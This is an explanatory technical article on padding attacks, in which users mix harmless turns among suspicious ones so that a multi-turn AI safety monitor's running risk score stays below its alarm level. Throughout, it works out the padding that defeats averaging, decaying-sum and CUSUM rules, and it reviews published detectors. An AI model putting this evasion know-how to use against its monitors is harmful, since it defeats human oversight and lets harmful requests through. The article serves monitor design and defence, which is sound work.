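# Low-risk padding attacks on cumulative-risk detectors

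## How a running risk score works and what padding does to it

A cumulative-risk detector is a safety monitor for conversations with an AI model. It keeps a running risk score, a single number for how dangerous the conversation looks so far. It updates the score after every turn (one user message and the model's reply) and acts once the score reaches a set level. In most designs, the score can fall as well as rise. In low-risk padding, a user with a harmful goal exploits this by mixing harmless turns in among the suspicious ones to keep the score below that level.

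### Why monitors score whole conversations

The simplest safety filter passes or blocks each message or exchange on its own, so harm that a user spreads over several turns can get through. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this failure conversational risk accumulation, in which every turn looks acceptable but the session as a whole is not. The turns might contain technical questions whose answers add up to a forbidden procedure, or harmless facts that together reveal a person's identity and location.

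How much a monitor gains from keeping a running score depends on the attack. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a running-score defence against two automated multi-turn attack methods. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a standard set of harmful requests, 63.5% of X-Teaming attacks succeeded against a rival defence that judged each turn separately, compared with 4.0% against the running score. For Tempest, the rates were 2.6% and 2.1%, so the running score made little difference. Ma and colleagues also found that over 70% of multi-turn attacks drew their first refusal at the second turn or later, which they take to show that a monitor must add up risk over time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a filter with no memory also checks the second and later turns.

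Computer security has the same problem with event logs. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company network and planted bundles of three faint anomalies, a few hours apart, on one person or service. A score that built up risk per person or service caught 70% of the bundles, while fixed signatures, which match each event alone, caught a quarter.

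### From a single turn to an alarm

A running risk score starts with a score for each turn. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, matches text patterns, which takes very little compute. Each category of suspicious phrase has a weight between 0.3 and 0.5, and a turn's score is the sum of the weights it matches, capped at 1. Ma and colleagues have a language model grade the turn from 1 to 5. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) covers users who want an AI agent's help in manipulating someone close to them. A judge model labels each turn, and the monitor adds up the labels' weights: 5 for financial grooming, 3 for isolating the victim, −1 for protective advice and −4 for a safe refusal. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) point out in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that before any scoring, someone has to choose which part of the transcript the monitor receives and at which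 messages it runs.

An update rule then folds the new per-turn score into the running one. Most of what follows about padding turns on this rule, and the common versions are short enough to write out:

- A plain sum adds every per-turn score to the total. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), a work on scam detection, includes this rule.
- A moving average, which the same work offers as the alternative, takes a fraction φ of the new score and 1 − φ of the old average. Recent messages count for more.
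- A decaying sum multiplies the old total by a factor below 1 and adds the new score. Tan and colleagues use 0.85 and never let the total drop below zero.
- A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, subtracts a baseline from each score before adding it, and also stops at zero. In *SafeDream* (2026) the baseline is the average score of harmless conversations, so an ordinary chat hovers near zero and a steady run of above-average turns makes the total climb.

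The detector then compares the running score with a threshold. Tan and colleagues raise an alarm when a single turn reaches 5, when the running score reaches 6, or when certain severe labels appear, whatever the total. Ma and colleagues use two thresholds to choose among three responses: a normal answer, an answer under safety constraints, and a refusal, after which their system refuses everything else in the conversation. Mishra and colleagues recommend more levels of response. The system first asks the user to clarify, then adds friction such as an extra login step, then hands the conversation to a more cautious model, and ends the session only if the risk persists.

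A monitor that only reads finished transcripts can help an investigator, but it runs too late to block or replace an answer. Tan and colleagues instead built one gate that checks the user's messages before the model answers and another that checks the answer afterwards and replaces it.

### Measuring whether it works

Suppose a monitor scores two attacks 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless conversations 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches one of the two attacks, so its recall, the share of attacks it catches, is 50%. It also flags one of the three harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 33%. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. The attack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

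Corll reports that the monitor caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). At those rates, a service where one conversation in 10,000 is an attack would see roughly 130 false alarms for every attack caught. This is why Pramod and colleagues first set a ceiling on the false positive rate, 10% in their case, and then measure how much a monitor catches.

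AUROC can mislead when reported alone. One variant that Mishra and colleagues tested had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 but still flagged every harmless session at its working threshold. It ranked the sessions correctly, but all their scores fell in a narrow band near the top.

### Why designers let the score fall

A score that only rises would prevent attackers from exploiting falling scores, but it would also add up the stray hits that harmless conversations collect. Corll's false alarms came from role-play, discussions of what AI systems can do, and fiction with authority figures. Ma and colleagues traced most of theirs to single words, such as "kill" in a question about killing a computer process.

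Suppose one harmless turn in fifty is wrongly given a risk score of 0.3, and the alarm goes off at a total of 3. A plain sum of the scores then reaches 3 after about 500 turns of ordinary use, so the threshold in effect limits how long a conversation can be.

People also change the subject. If someone asks about poisons for a crime novel in the morning and about a spreadsheet in the afternoon, the first question doesn't make the second suspicious. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes avoiding early refusals in such exploratory but harmless conversations as part of the detection task.

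Canale varied the half-life of risk, the time in which an old score loses half its value. Increasing it from 1 hour to 24 hours raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day. With alerts limited to a budget of ten false positives a day, the share of attacks found fell from 0.56 to 0.33. Harmless noise accumulated faster than evidence of attacks, so real attacks ranked lower among the alerts. The experiment used simulated security logs, with three runs per setting, and the best half-life for a chat monitor could be quite different, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the data being logs. Canale concludes that slow attacks should be handled by a separate detector with a longer horizon, rather than by lengthening the half-life of the main score.

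Some forgetting is meant to save memory and computation. The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) takes in at most 24 turns and drops the oldest when a conversation runs longer. Mishra and colleagues suggest letting old disclosures fade in very long sessions, both to keep the score current and to limit the size of their record of who and what the conversation has mentioned.

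### Padding and its two routes

Padding means adding harmless turns to keep a running risk score low. It works by dilution or decay, depending on the update rule. In dilution, harmless turns lower an average or a ratio by adding to the count. In decay, past risk shrinks with each new turn or over time.

In a made-up example, each suspicious turn scores 4, each harmless turn scores 0, and the decaying sum halves its old value at every turn.

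| Rule and alarm level | Three suspicious turns in a row (4, 4, 4) | The same turns with padding (0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, alarm at 3 | 4, 4, 4: alarm at the first turn | 0, 2, 1.3, 2, 1.6, 2: no alarm |
| Decaying sum, alarm at 6 | 4, 6, 7: alarm at the second turn | 0, 4, 2, 5, 2.5, 5.25: no alarm |
| Plain sum, alarm at 12 | 4, 8, 12: alarm at the third turn | 0, 4, 4, 8, 8, 12: alarm at the sixth turn |

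If the padded pattern went on forever, the average would never exceed 2 and the decaying sum would level off at about 5.3. Padding can't change the plain sum, which triggers an alarm at the third suspicious turn either way, though stray hits can add to it.

Harmless turns lower an average wherever they appear, but they lower a decaying sum only when they follow a suspicious turn, because until then the sum is zero. A harmless opening is especially useful to an attacker facing an average, since otherwise the first suspicious turn would make up the whole average. A moving average is vulnerable to both a harmless opening and decay after a suspicious turn. Where a rule gives safe content a negative weight, as Tan and colleagues do, a harmless turn also subtracts from the score directly, in addition to the decay.

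Padding leaves the suspicious turns of an attack unchanged and surrounds them with low-risk ones. Two other tactics also spread an attack over many turns, but they make each suspicious turn look milder. In gradual escalation, the user starts with innocent questions and makes each request a little bolder than the last. In fragmentation, or decomposition, the user splits one harmful request into parts. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a series of sub-requests that achieve the harmful goal together while none achieves it alone.

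The distinction matters for the defender because a running score can only add up the risk that the per-turn scorer detects. Corll ran the pattern-based monitor on a set of escalation attacks written in innocent language, and it caught none of them with either an averaging or an accumulating rule. Every turn scored zero, so there was nothing to accumulate and an attacker would not have needed padding.

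Attackers can split a harmful request into fragments and put harmless requests between them. The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues includes 582 harmful requests, each split into three to thirteen fragments with a median of seven, and a harder version of the same set. To build the harder version, they inserted an unrelated harmless request into each gap between consecutive fragments with a probability of one half. A seven-fragment attack has six gaps, so it gains three harmless requests on average.

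### What the attacker knows and what padding costs

A defender should assume that the attacker knows a running score exists and roughly how it falls, and can produce turns that the scorer will rate as harmless. The attacker usually can't read the score or change it directly, but refusals and warnings reveal something about it, which is why Mishra and colleagues advise leaving threshold values out of explanations to users. Little about the published designs is secret, since Corll has released default settings and code, and so have Tan and colleagues. The attacker doesn't need the exact decay factor either, because an attacker who is unsure can send a few more harmless turns than necessary.

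*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) tests a defence for AI agents that use tools. The attacker knows the defence and sends up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one. Each harmless request triggers a real tool call that reads information without changing anything. The requests come in a fixed order, so the test is easier for the defence than one in which the attacker adjusts the padding to its responses.

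Padding makes an attack longer, slower and more expensive. An attack in seven parts with three harmless turns in every gap takes 25 turns instead of 7. A chat model typically works from the whole transcript for each reply, so with turns of equal length it has to process nearly twelve times as much text, although caching can make much of that cheaper. The conversation also uses up the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. If the early answers drop out of that window, the model can no longer put the parts together and the attacker has to do so. All this is tedious for a person typing by hand but a small expense for an attacker using a script. Where risk decays with elapsed time, the attacker may not need harmless turns. With the six-hour half-life that Canale uses by default, waiting a day removes fifteen sixteenths of the old score.

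Padding also increases the defender's computation. The three signals that Mishra and colleagues use took 73 milliseconds per turn to compute in an 8-turn session and 1,743 milliseconds per turn in a 128-turn session, because the monitor recomputes them over the growing transcript.

### An unsettled name

Researchers haven't agreed on a name for the tactic. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* uses the term "Benign-History Dilution Attack". Mishra and colleagues test "interleaved benign turns", and they use "context stuffing" for a harmful turn placed between long harmless distractors, where the length of the text contributes to the effect as well as the number of turns. Corll writes that harmless opening turns "dilute" the share of suspicious ones. Searches of the web and of preprint servers found no work that uses the phrase "low-risk padding", so it is a description and not an established term.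 In malware detection, "padding" means extra bytes that an attacker appends to a file to mislead a classifier.

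## Averages and ratios: how harmless turns dilute a score

An average is the obvious way to combine per-turn scores into one number, but it can never exceed the highest of those scores, however the turns are weighted. A detector that averages and has a threshold of 0.7 therefore raises no alarm unless at least one turn scores 0.7 or more. This is awkward for a multi-turn monitor, because a filter with no memory and the same threshold would catch everything the average catches, at the same turn or earlier.

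Harmless turns lower the average score. Suppose the turns so far have an average score of A and a total weight of W. A new turn with score s and weight w moves the average to A + (s − A) × w/(W + w), so any turn that scores below the current average lowers it. With equal weights, adding four turns that score 0 to four that score 0.5 cuts the average from 0.5 to 0.25.

Corll examines an average that favours recent turns, with weights that rise in equal steps from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. If every turn has the same score s, the weights cancel and the average is s, however many turns there are. Twenty turns at 0.5 therefore score the same as one such turn alone, so the average does not reflect persistence. This proof covers only equal scores, and Corll slightly overstates it by adding that a single suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation also gets the same score. If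 three clean turns come before one turn at 0.5, the last turn has 2/6 of the total weight and the average is 0.17. This is worse for the defender than Corll's claim suggests, because the clean turns have removed two thirds of the signal.

Corll also ran the weighted average on nine handwritten attack sequences. In five of them, every user turn matched a suspicious pattern, yet those five scored only between 0.3 and 0.5, below the 0.7 threshold.

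### Peak plus accumulation

Corll's replacement keeps the highest per-turn score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (matching turns ÷ all turns) + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The detector caps the result at 1 and blocks the request if the result is 0.7 or above. A turn matches if it contains any phrase on the detector's lists. Phrases that try to put the model into another role have a weight of 0.5, and instructions planted for later have a weight of 0.4. Claims that someone in authority has given permission have a weight of 0.3, as does probing for a way around the rules. The 0.45 is the persistence factor, which sets how much the share of matching turns can contribute.

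Two bonuses can raise the score. The first adds 0.2 when the per-turn scores rise strictly over three or more turns in a row. The second adds 0.7, enough to block without any other evidence, when a user keeps sending nearly the same message. It applies when three or more successive pairs of messages have a similarity above 0.5. Similarity is the number of three-word sequences that both messages contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. Messages under 20 tokens (words or parts of words) don't count, because short replies resemble each other anyway.

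Take a conversation with four matching turns, all in the 0.5 category, and no bonuses:

| Turns in the conversation | Peak | 0.45 × share of matching turns | Score | Result at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | Block |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.725 | Block |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 | Allow |

With more padding the score keeps sinking towards 0.5 but never gets there. The peak survives padding and the ratio does not.

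The diversity term survives too, because it counts the categories that have appeared anywhere in the conversation. Some conversations therefore stay at or above the threshold however much padding is added. A single turn that matches two categories scores at least 0.6, and the diversity term adds 0.15. Three categories in separate turns are also enough. Only two of the four categories weigh as little as 0.3, so the peak is at least 0.4, and the diversity term adds 0.3. Padding can still work for an attack that sticks to one category, or to two in separate turns. The bonuses offer less protection than they seem to, since both depend on consecutive turns and a harmless turn in between can break the run.

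### What the evaluation measured

Corll found no public collection of multi-turn injection attacks and built one. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences that fit the detector's four categories from WildJailbreak, a public set of adversarial prompts. Corll assembled these into 579 conversations and added the nine handwritten ones. The harmless conversations were 10,000 real ones from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT use, and 66 constructed ones. Overall, the detector had 90.8% recall and a 1.20% false positive rate, but recall varied a lot with the type of attack.

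| Type of attack | Conversations | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category throughout | 179 | 39 | 78% |
| Several categories | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Rising scores after a harmless opening | 100 | 15 | 85% |
| Handwritten | 9 | 0 | 100% |

Corll attributes the 15 misses in the third row to dilution by the harmless opening turns, which lowered the share of matching turns. The 100 conversations in that row are the only attacks that Corll describes as containing harmless turns by design, and those turns all come at the start. No attacker mixes harmless turns in throughout the conversation or adjusts the amount of padding to the formula.

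Corll describes the other 39 misses as conversations that use only a category with weight 0.3, and calculates that such a conversation scores 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.75 when every turn matches. But 0.75 is above the threshold, so the detector should have caught them. Most likely, some turns in each conversation matched nothing. With three matches in four turns, the score is 0.64 and the detector misses the attack. If so, the ratio caused all 54 misses, and 39 of them required no deliberate padding.

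Low-weight attacks also explain a jump in recall. Corll varied the persistence factor from 0.15 to 0.65 and found that recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8% between 0.375 and 0.4, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. A conversation that matches a 0.3 category on every turn scores 0.3 plus the persistence factor, which reaches the 0.7 threshold exactly when the factor is 0.4, so a block of near-identical test attacks crossed it together. Real attacks would vary more, so recall would probably rise more gradually. Above 0.4, each gain in recall adds more false positives, and a factor of 0.6 gives 95.9% recall at 1.51% false positives. Corll chose 0.45 because it gave the best balance of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) on the same conversations used for the headline figures, so those figures are somewhat optimistic.

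Raising the factor also does little to prevent padding. In the worked example, a factor of 0.6 would keep the block in place up to 12 turns, compared with 9 at 0.45.

A bigger reservation is that 60 of the constructed "harmless" conversations each contain one injection turn among three or four harmless ones. Corll labels them benign to check that the detector tolerates an isolated suspicious phrase. It tolerated all 60, which was close to guaranteed because the formula gives only 0.61 for one match in four turns with a peak of 0.5. The label is reasonable if a user happens to quote a dubious sentence, but wrong if an attacker needs only one open step and surrounds it with small talk. The two conversations can look the same, so the test rewards a detector for allowing conversations with the same pattern as a padded attack. If those 60 counted as attacks, recall would drop from 90.8% to 82.4%.

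The harmless conversations from WildChat may also be easier to classify than real traffic. Corll kept only those with at least three user turns and no turn marked as toxic, which removes many of the chats most likely to set off a false alarm.

Finally, the 90.8% applies only to attacks that use the kind of phrase the detector looks for. Recall was zero on the innocently worded escalation attacks and on a set of social-engineering attacks. Corll excluded both sets from the results as beyond what phrase matching can do, which is fair as a statement of scope.

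### Counting matches instead of taking their share

The simplest fix is to replace the ratio with a count. Suppose each matching turn added 0.1125, a quarter of 0.45, to the peak. Four matching turns in the 0.5 category would then score 0.95 whether the conversation had 4 turns, 10 or 1,000, so padding would not lower the score.

The ratio was useful, though, because it adjusted for length. A count, like a plain sum, keeps collecting accidental matches as a conversation gets longer. If one harmless turn in a hundred matches a pattern by accident, independently of the others, and four matches trigger an alarm, then about 2% of harmless 100-turn conversations would trigger it, compared with about 74% of harmless 500-turn conversations. The false alarms would fall on the people who use the service most, who also have the most to lose from an interrupted conversation.

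In real conversations, detector hits tend to cluster. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) ran a word list and a moderation classifier over about 1.5 million user turns. At least one detector fired on 4.96% of the turns but in only 6.82% of the conversations. Some of these hits were genuine, since the study was designed to find abuse and attempts to override the model's rules, so 4.96% is not a false positive rate. It does suggest how quickly hits from a sensitive detector could add up. At that average rate, an 80-turn conversation would collect about four. The count would rise faster still if the hits fell on the same few users, for instance in a long role-play where the same phrase keeps coming back. Counting distinct phrases instead of matching turns would help with the role-play, but it would also let an attacker repeat a phrase without raising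 the count.

A designer can subtract the number of accidental hits expected in a conversation of that length, which is the idea behind CUSUM, but harmless turns then lower the score again.

### Searching for the densest stretch

Another option is to calculate the ratio over a short window. The detector finds the share of matching turns in every run of, say, four consecutive turns and uses the highest. This works well against a long harmless opening. Fifty clean turns followed by four matching ones at 0.5 score 0.53 with the ordinary ratio and 0.95 with the windowed one. Padding spread evenly through the conversation is harder to catch. If no run of four contains more than one match, the share stays at 0.25 and the score at 0.61. The attacker needs more padding than before, but can still get through.

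The score depends on the length of the window. With a window of one turn, the share is 1 as soon as anything matches, and even a 0.3 category reaches 0.75, so every stray phrase causes a block. With a window of ten turns, a burst of four matches after a harmless opening gives a share of at most 0.4 and a score of 0.68. A detector could try every length and keep the highest score, a procedure statisticians have studied for decades as the scan statistic.

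Walther (2021), in *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values*, reviews how searching many windows raises the highest score that noise alone produces. The basic model is a sequence of n noisy measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, which may contain a stretch with a raised average. For each window of w measurements, the scan divides the sum by the square root of w, so that windows of different lengths are comparable. Even with no signal, the highest value among windows of length w is near √(2 ln(n/w)), because with so many windows, some will be high by chance. For 100 measurements, that is about 3.0 for single measurements and 2.1 for windows of ten. For 1,000 measurements, it is about 3.7 for single measurements.

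A detector that looks for the densest stretch needs a threshold that rises slowly with conversation length and differs for each window length. If it uses one threshold for all windows, short windows that score high by chance push that threshold up, and the detector misses longer, fainter attacks that a lower one would have caught. Walther reports that with thresholds adjusted to length, searching every window length loses almost no detection power in large samples compared with knowing the right length beforehand. In small samples, which include most conversations, the simplest adjustment overcorrects and makes short bursts harder to detect. Chat scores also don't behave like the independent, bell-shaped noise the model assumes. One of the methods Walther describes avoids that assumption by grouping windows of similar length and finding a threshold for each group by simulation. A chat monitor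 could set thresholds for similar groups using a large stock of real harmless conversations.

The best evidence that windows beat averages comes from inside single prompts. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and can score each token separately. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) introduced to this field the rule of averaging token scores over a sliding window and taking the highest average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a version of it on requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them attached to huge amounts of ordinary code. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones. A more elaborate probe that used the highest average over ten tokens missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless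 prompts, though part of that gain comes from its other improvements. Two of the probes that relied on the highest-scoring tokens alone missed no long attacks, but flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts. With hundreds of thousands of tokens, a single high score is too easy to reach by chance, as Walther's formula would suggest.

The evidence is thinner for whole turns. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) adapted a detector that pairs a text with the reply "Sure" and works out how training on that pair would change the model. The closer this change is to the one that known unsafe prompts produce, the higher the score. They joined the user's messages within each window into one text, scored it, and kept the highest score in the conversation. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 537 human-written attacks and 2,000 WildChat conversations of similar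 length, the AUROC was 0.81 for single turns, 0.76 for windows of three and 0.74 for the whole history. Among conversations of seven or more user turns, the gap widened to 0.86 against 0.74. Sheta and colleagues attribute the gap to dilution, because unrelated text pulls the combined signal away from the unsafe direction. But the best window was a single turn, so the result supports using the peak and offers little support for density.

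That result didn't carry over to a second model, either. On Qwen2.5-7B the whole history did best, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.56 for single turns, both close to chance. Against 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, an automated method that escalates gradually, single turns on Llama scored 0.50 and windows of three scored 0.31, so with the three-turn windows the attacks usually looked safer than ordinary chats. Thresholds also carried over poorly from artificial to real conversations. With a three-turn window, a threshold that flagged 9% of artificial harmless conversations flagged 91% of real ones.

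## Decay and expiry: how a score forgets

Harmless turns can't dilute a decaying sum, but each one shrinks what earlier turns contributed. The update rule is

c(t) = λ × c(t − 1) + r(t)

where c(t) is the running score after turn t, r(t) is the score of turn t alone, and λ (lambda) is the decay factor, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a suspicious turn with score r comes once every k turns, and the turns in between score 0. From one suspicious turn to the next, the old total shrinks by a factor of λ^k. Right after the nth suspicious turn, the running score is

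r × (1 + λ^k + λ^(2k) + … + λ^((n−1)k))

This approaches r/(1 − λ^k) but never reaches it. If the alarm threshold is at or above that limit, the attack can go on forever.

A hypothetical detector has λ = 0.8 and raises an alarm at a score of 6. Suspicious turns score 3, harmless turns score 0, and the first turn is suspicious.

| Suspicious turns | Limit of the score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 15 | Turn 3 |
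| One in 2 | 8.33 | Turn 5 |
| One in 3 | 6.15 | Turn 16 |
| One in 4 | 5.08 | Never |

One more harmless turn in each gap prevents the late alarm entirely. Even when the late alarm does come, it may be of little use, because by turn 16 the user has sent six suspicious messages, compared with three when the alarm comes at turn 3 or turn 5.

For a threshold T, the attack escapes detection if k is at least ln(1 − r/T)/ln λ, which is 3.1 here. This equals the half-life of the score in turns because a suspicious turn scores exactly half the threshold in this example. The attacker therefore has to let slightly more than one half-life pass between suspicious turns.

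Uneven spacing doesn't help the attacker much. Under the update rule, the mean per-turn score over a long conversation equals (1 − λ) times the mean running score. To avoid an alarm, the attacker must keep the running score below T, and therefore the mean per-turn score below (1 − λ) × T, or 1.2 in the example. A decaying sum can therefore miss an attack with no padding at all. If every turn scores 1, the running score levels off at 5, whereas a plain sum would reach the threshold of 6 on the sixth turn.

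### What slower forgetting costs

A designer can force the attacker to pad more by raising λ or lowering the threshold, but either change also increases false alarms. The last column gives the share of harmless 20-turn conversations that set off the alarm, assuming each turn independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being scored 3 by mistake.

| λ | Threshold | Least padding that avoids the alarm | False alarms |
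|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | One suspicious turn in 4 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 5 | One in 5 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 4 | One in 7 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 6 | One in 7 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 6 | One in 14 | 7% |

Lowering the threshold to 4 forces the attacker to add as much padding as raising λ to 0.9 does, but it causes more than three times as many false alarms. At a threshold of 4, two stray hits within four turns of each other are enough to trigger a false alarm, while a threshold of 6 requires at least three at any λ below 1. Slower decay is therefore better for short conversations.

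The advantage shrinks as conversations get longer, because a slowly decaying score also takes longer to reach its long-run average. For harmless conversations, that average is 0.15/(1 − λ), which is 0.75 at λ = 0.8 and 3 at λ = 0.95. At λ = 0.975 it is 6, so ordinary use alone holds the score around the alarm level.

An attacker who pads down to one suspicious turn in twenty, at random intervals, produces the same stream of scores as an ordinary user. No setting or rule that uses only those scores can distinguish the two. To catch this attacker, the scorer would have to get better at separating stray hits from real ones.

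### CUSUM subtracts a fixed amount

CUSUM takes away a fixed amount at every turn instead of a percentage. If x is the score of the new turn and κ (kappa) is the baseline, the running score G becomes

G = max(0, G + x − κ)

E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published the test in 1954 for industrial quality control, where a small, lasting fault matters more than one odd item.

If the invented detector uses this rule with κ = 1 and the same threshold of 6, a suspicious turn adds 2 and a harmless turn removes 1. If every turn is suspicious, the alarm still comes at turn 3. If every second turn is suspicious, the score gains 1 every two turns and the alarm comes at turn 9. If one turn in three is suspicious, the changes of +2, −1 and −1 cancel, so the score keeps rising to 2 and falling back to 0 for as long as the conversation lasts.

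In this setting CUSUM does worse than the decaying sum, which catches a pattern of one suspicious turn in three at turn 16. But the ranking depends on κ. With κ = 0.5, CUSUM catches even a pattern of one suspicious turn in four, at turn 17, which the decaying sum never catches.

An evenly padded attack eventually triggers the alarm if its average score per turn exceeds κ, and the threshold T only determines when. If the average doesn't exceed κ and no single turn can reach the threshold on its own, the alarm never comes. Bursts can't keep the average well above κ for long without triggering the alarm, because until then the scores over n turns must add up to less than T + κn, which is 6 + n when T = 6 and κ = 1.

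The designer would therefore like a very small κ, but κ has to stay above the average score of harmless conversations, 0.15 in the example, or stray hits will push G up during ordinary use. Lowering κ toward that average means an attacker needs more padding, but it also means harmless users set off the alarm more often.

### An optimality proof that assumes a different opponent

CUSUM has stronger theoretical support than any other rule in this area. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM, also known as Page's rule, is optimal, and designers of chat monitors cite the result.

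The proof concerns a stream of observations whose distribution changes at an unknown moment. Among all rules that average at least γ observations before a false alarm, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay between the change and the alarm. In this version, each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of its probability after the change divided by its probability before. The simple x − κ is a substitute for that ratio.

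*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) sets out the conditions under which the delay is roughly ln(γ)/D for large γ, where D is the average evidence per observation after the change. The observations are independent, and they follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution permanently afterwards. Raising γ from a thousand to a million then makes false alarms rarer but only doubles the delay.

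CUSUM's optimality guarantee assumes that messages are independent and that they all follow the same new distribution once the attack begins. Conversations violate independence even without an attacker, since each message responds to the last. Padding violates the second assumption, because harmless turns keep coming after the attack has begun. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) includes in its worst case an opponent who times the change using everything observed so far. So CUSUM is optimal against an attacker who picks the worst moment to start, but not against one who also chooses what the attack will look like.

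Ramtin and colleagues study that second opponent, who knows γ and picks an after-change distribution that is closer to normal when γ is larger. If it is close enough, the delay grows in proportion to γ, so the system waits about as long for a real alarm as for a false one. They show this for bell-shaped and exponential measurements, not for chat scores, but the same idea applies to padding. A user who makes each turn suspicious with a small probability produces a mixture that is mostly the normal distribution. This slows the attack, and Ramtin and colleagues measure the damage as the delay multiplied by a quantity that shrinks as the attack gets closer to normal.

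*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes an attack on electricity network monitoring that is even closer to padding. An attacker who alternates between active and quiet periods can keep the average CUSUM score below the threshold. The paper derives the maximum share of time that such an attacker can be active. This maximum doesn't depend on the threshold, just as the balance in the chat example depended only on κ. A system with a strict limit on false alarms is more exposed because its high threshold lets the score rise further without triggering an alarm.

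The countermeasure there is a Shewhart test, which runs alongside CUSUM and compares each observation with a separate, high threshold. This helps when the active periods are intense. In the invented detector, a single-turn threshold would have to be 3 to catch anything, and every stray hit would trigger it.

Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, argue that a short average delay is the wrong goal when a threat does its damage within a fixed time, because an alarm after that time is a miss. They propose maximising the probability of detection within a set window, while limiting the probability of a false alarm in any window, given that none has occurred before it.

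That suits chat monitors better on both counts. An alarm that comes after the last fragment of an attack is useless, and users care whether their own conversation gets interrupted. A long average time to a false alarm doesn't protect them, because a rule could stay silent for 1,000 turns, then fire at nearly every turn, and still have a long average. However, capping the chance of a false alarm in any 20 turns at 1% does guarantee an average of at least 1,981 turns before a false alarm, by a bound that Sokolov and colleagues prove. Their model has only one temporary change, though, and padding produces many.

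### CUSUM in a chat monitor

*SafeDream* is the most developed use of CUSUM on conversations. At every turn, it runs the conversation so far through a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a small network turns the model's internal activity into a probability r that the model is about to comply with something harmful. CUSUM then adds the log-odds of r, ln(r/(1 − r)), minus the average log-odds in harmless conversations, to its running score.

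Converting probabilities to log-odds stretches the ends of the scale. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6, while 0.1 and 0.01 become -2.2 and -4.6. Scores near 0 or 1 therefore count for much more than scores near 0.5.

When G is below the alarm threshold but above a set fraction of it, a second small network simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight futures with user messages from known attacks and eight with harmless messages, each three turns long. If G ends up much higher in the attack futures than in the harmless ones, the system raises the alarm early.

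The results come from three public sets of multi-turn attacks. The harmless comparison conversations have matching topics and similar lengths, and GPT-4o wrote them.

| | XGuard-Train | SafeDialBench | SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| False positive rate | 7.9% | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Average lead of the alarm | 1.11 turns | 1.20 turns | 1.06 turns |

The lead is the number of turns by which the alarm comes before the first reply that at least two of three safety classifiers judged harmful. Five guard models that judged each turn separately all had negative leads, so on average they flagged an attack only after the harmful reply. The strongest alternative, a retrained version of the chat model, had leads of 0.31 to 0.55 turns and somewhat fewer false positives.

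Without CUSUM, the system caught more attacks on XGuard-Train (93.8% instead of 88.7%) and caught them earlier, but its false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 13.8%. So in this system, accumulation mainly reduces false alarms by making the detector wait for more evidence, and padding attacks exploit that delay.

None of the experiments in *SafeDream* inserts harmless turns into an attack, and the XGuard-Train conversations average around five turns, which leaves little room for padding. In the closest test, shuffling the turns lowered the AUROC of the turn-by-turn model from 0.908 to 0.633. This shows that the model relies on the order of an attack's turns. Harmless turns would interrupt that order, but the test doesn't show whether they would raise or lower the score.

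Since the score at each turn comes from the whole conversation so far, a harmless message after several suspicious ones might still get a raised score, which would make it poor padding. But the system doesn't simulate futures while G is below the intermediate zone, so the simulation can't catch a padded attack that keeps G there.

If the baseline is exactly the harmless average, nothing pulls G down on average in a harmless conversation. Because G also can't fall below zero, random fluctuations make it wander upwards. If the turns are independent, its typical height grows with the square root of the number of turns, so it would be about ten times as high after 500 turns as after 5. A deployed version would need a baseline somewhat above the average, which would let each padding turn lower G by more.

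### Decay by the clock

The rules so far forget a little at every turn. Others forget as time passes, and then an attacker can simply wait.

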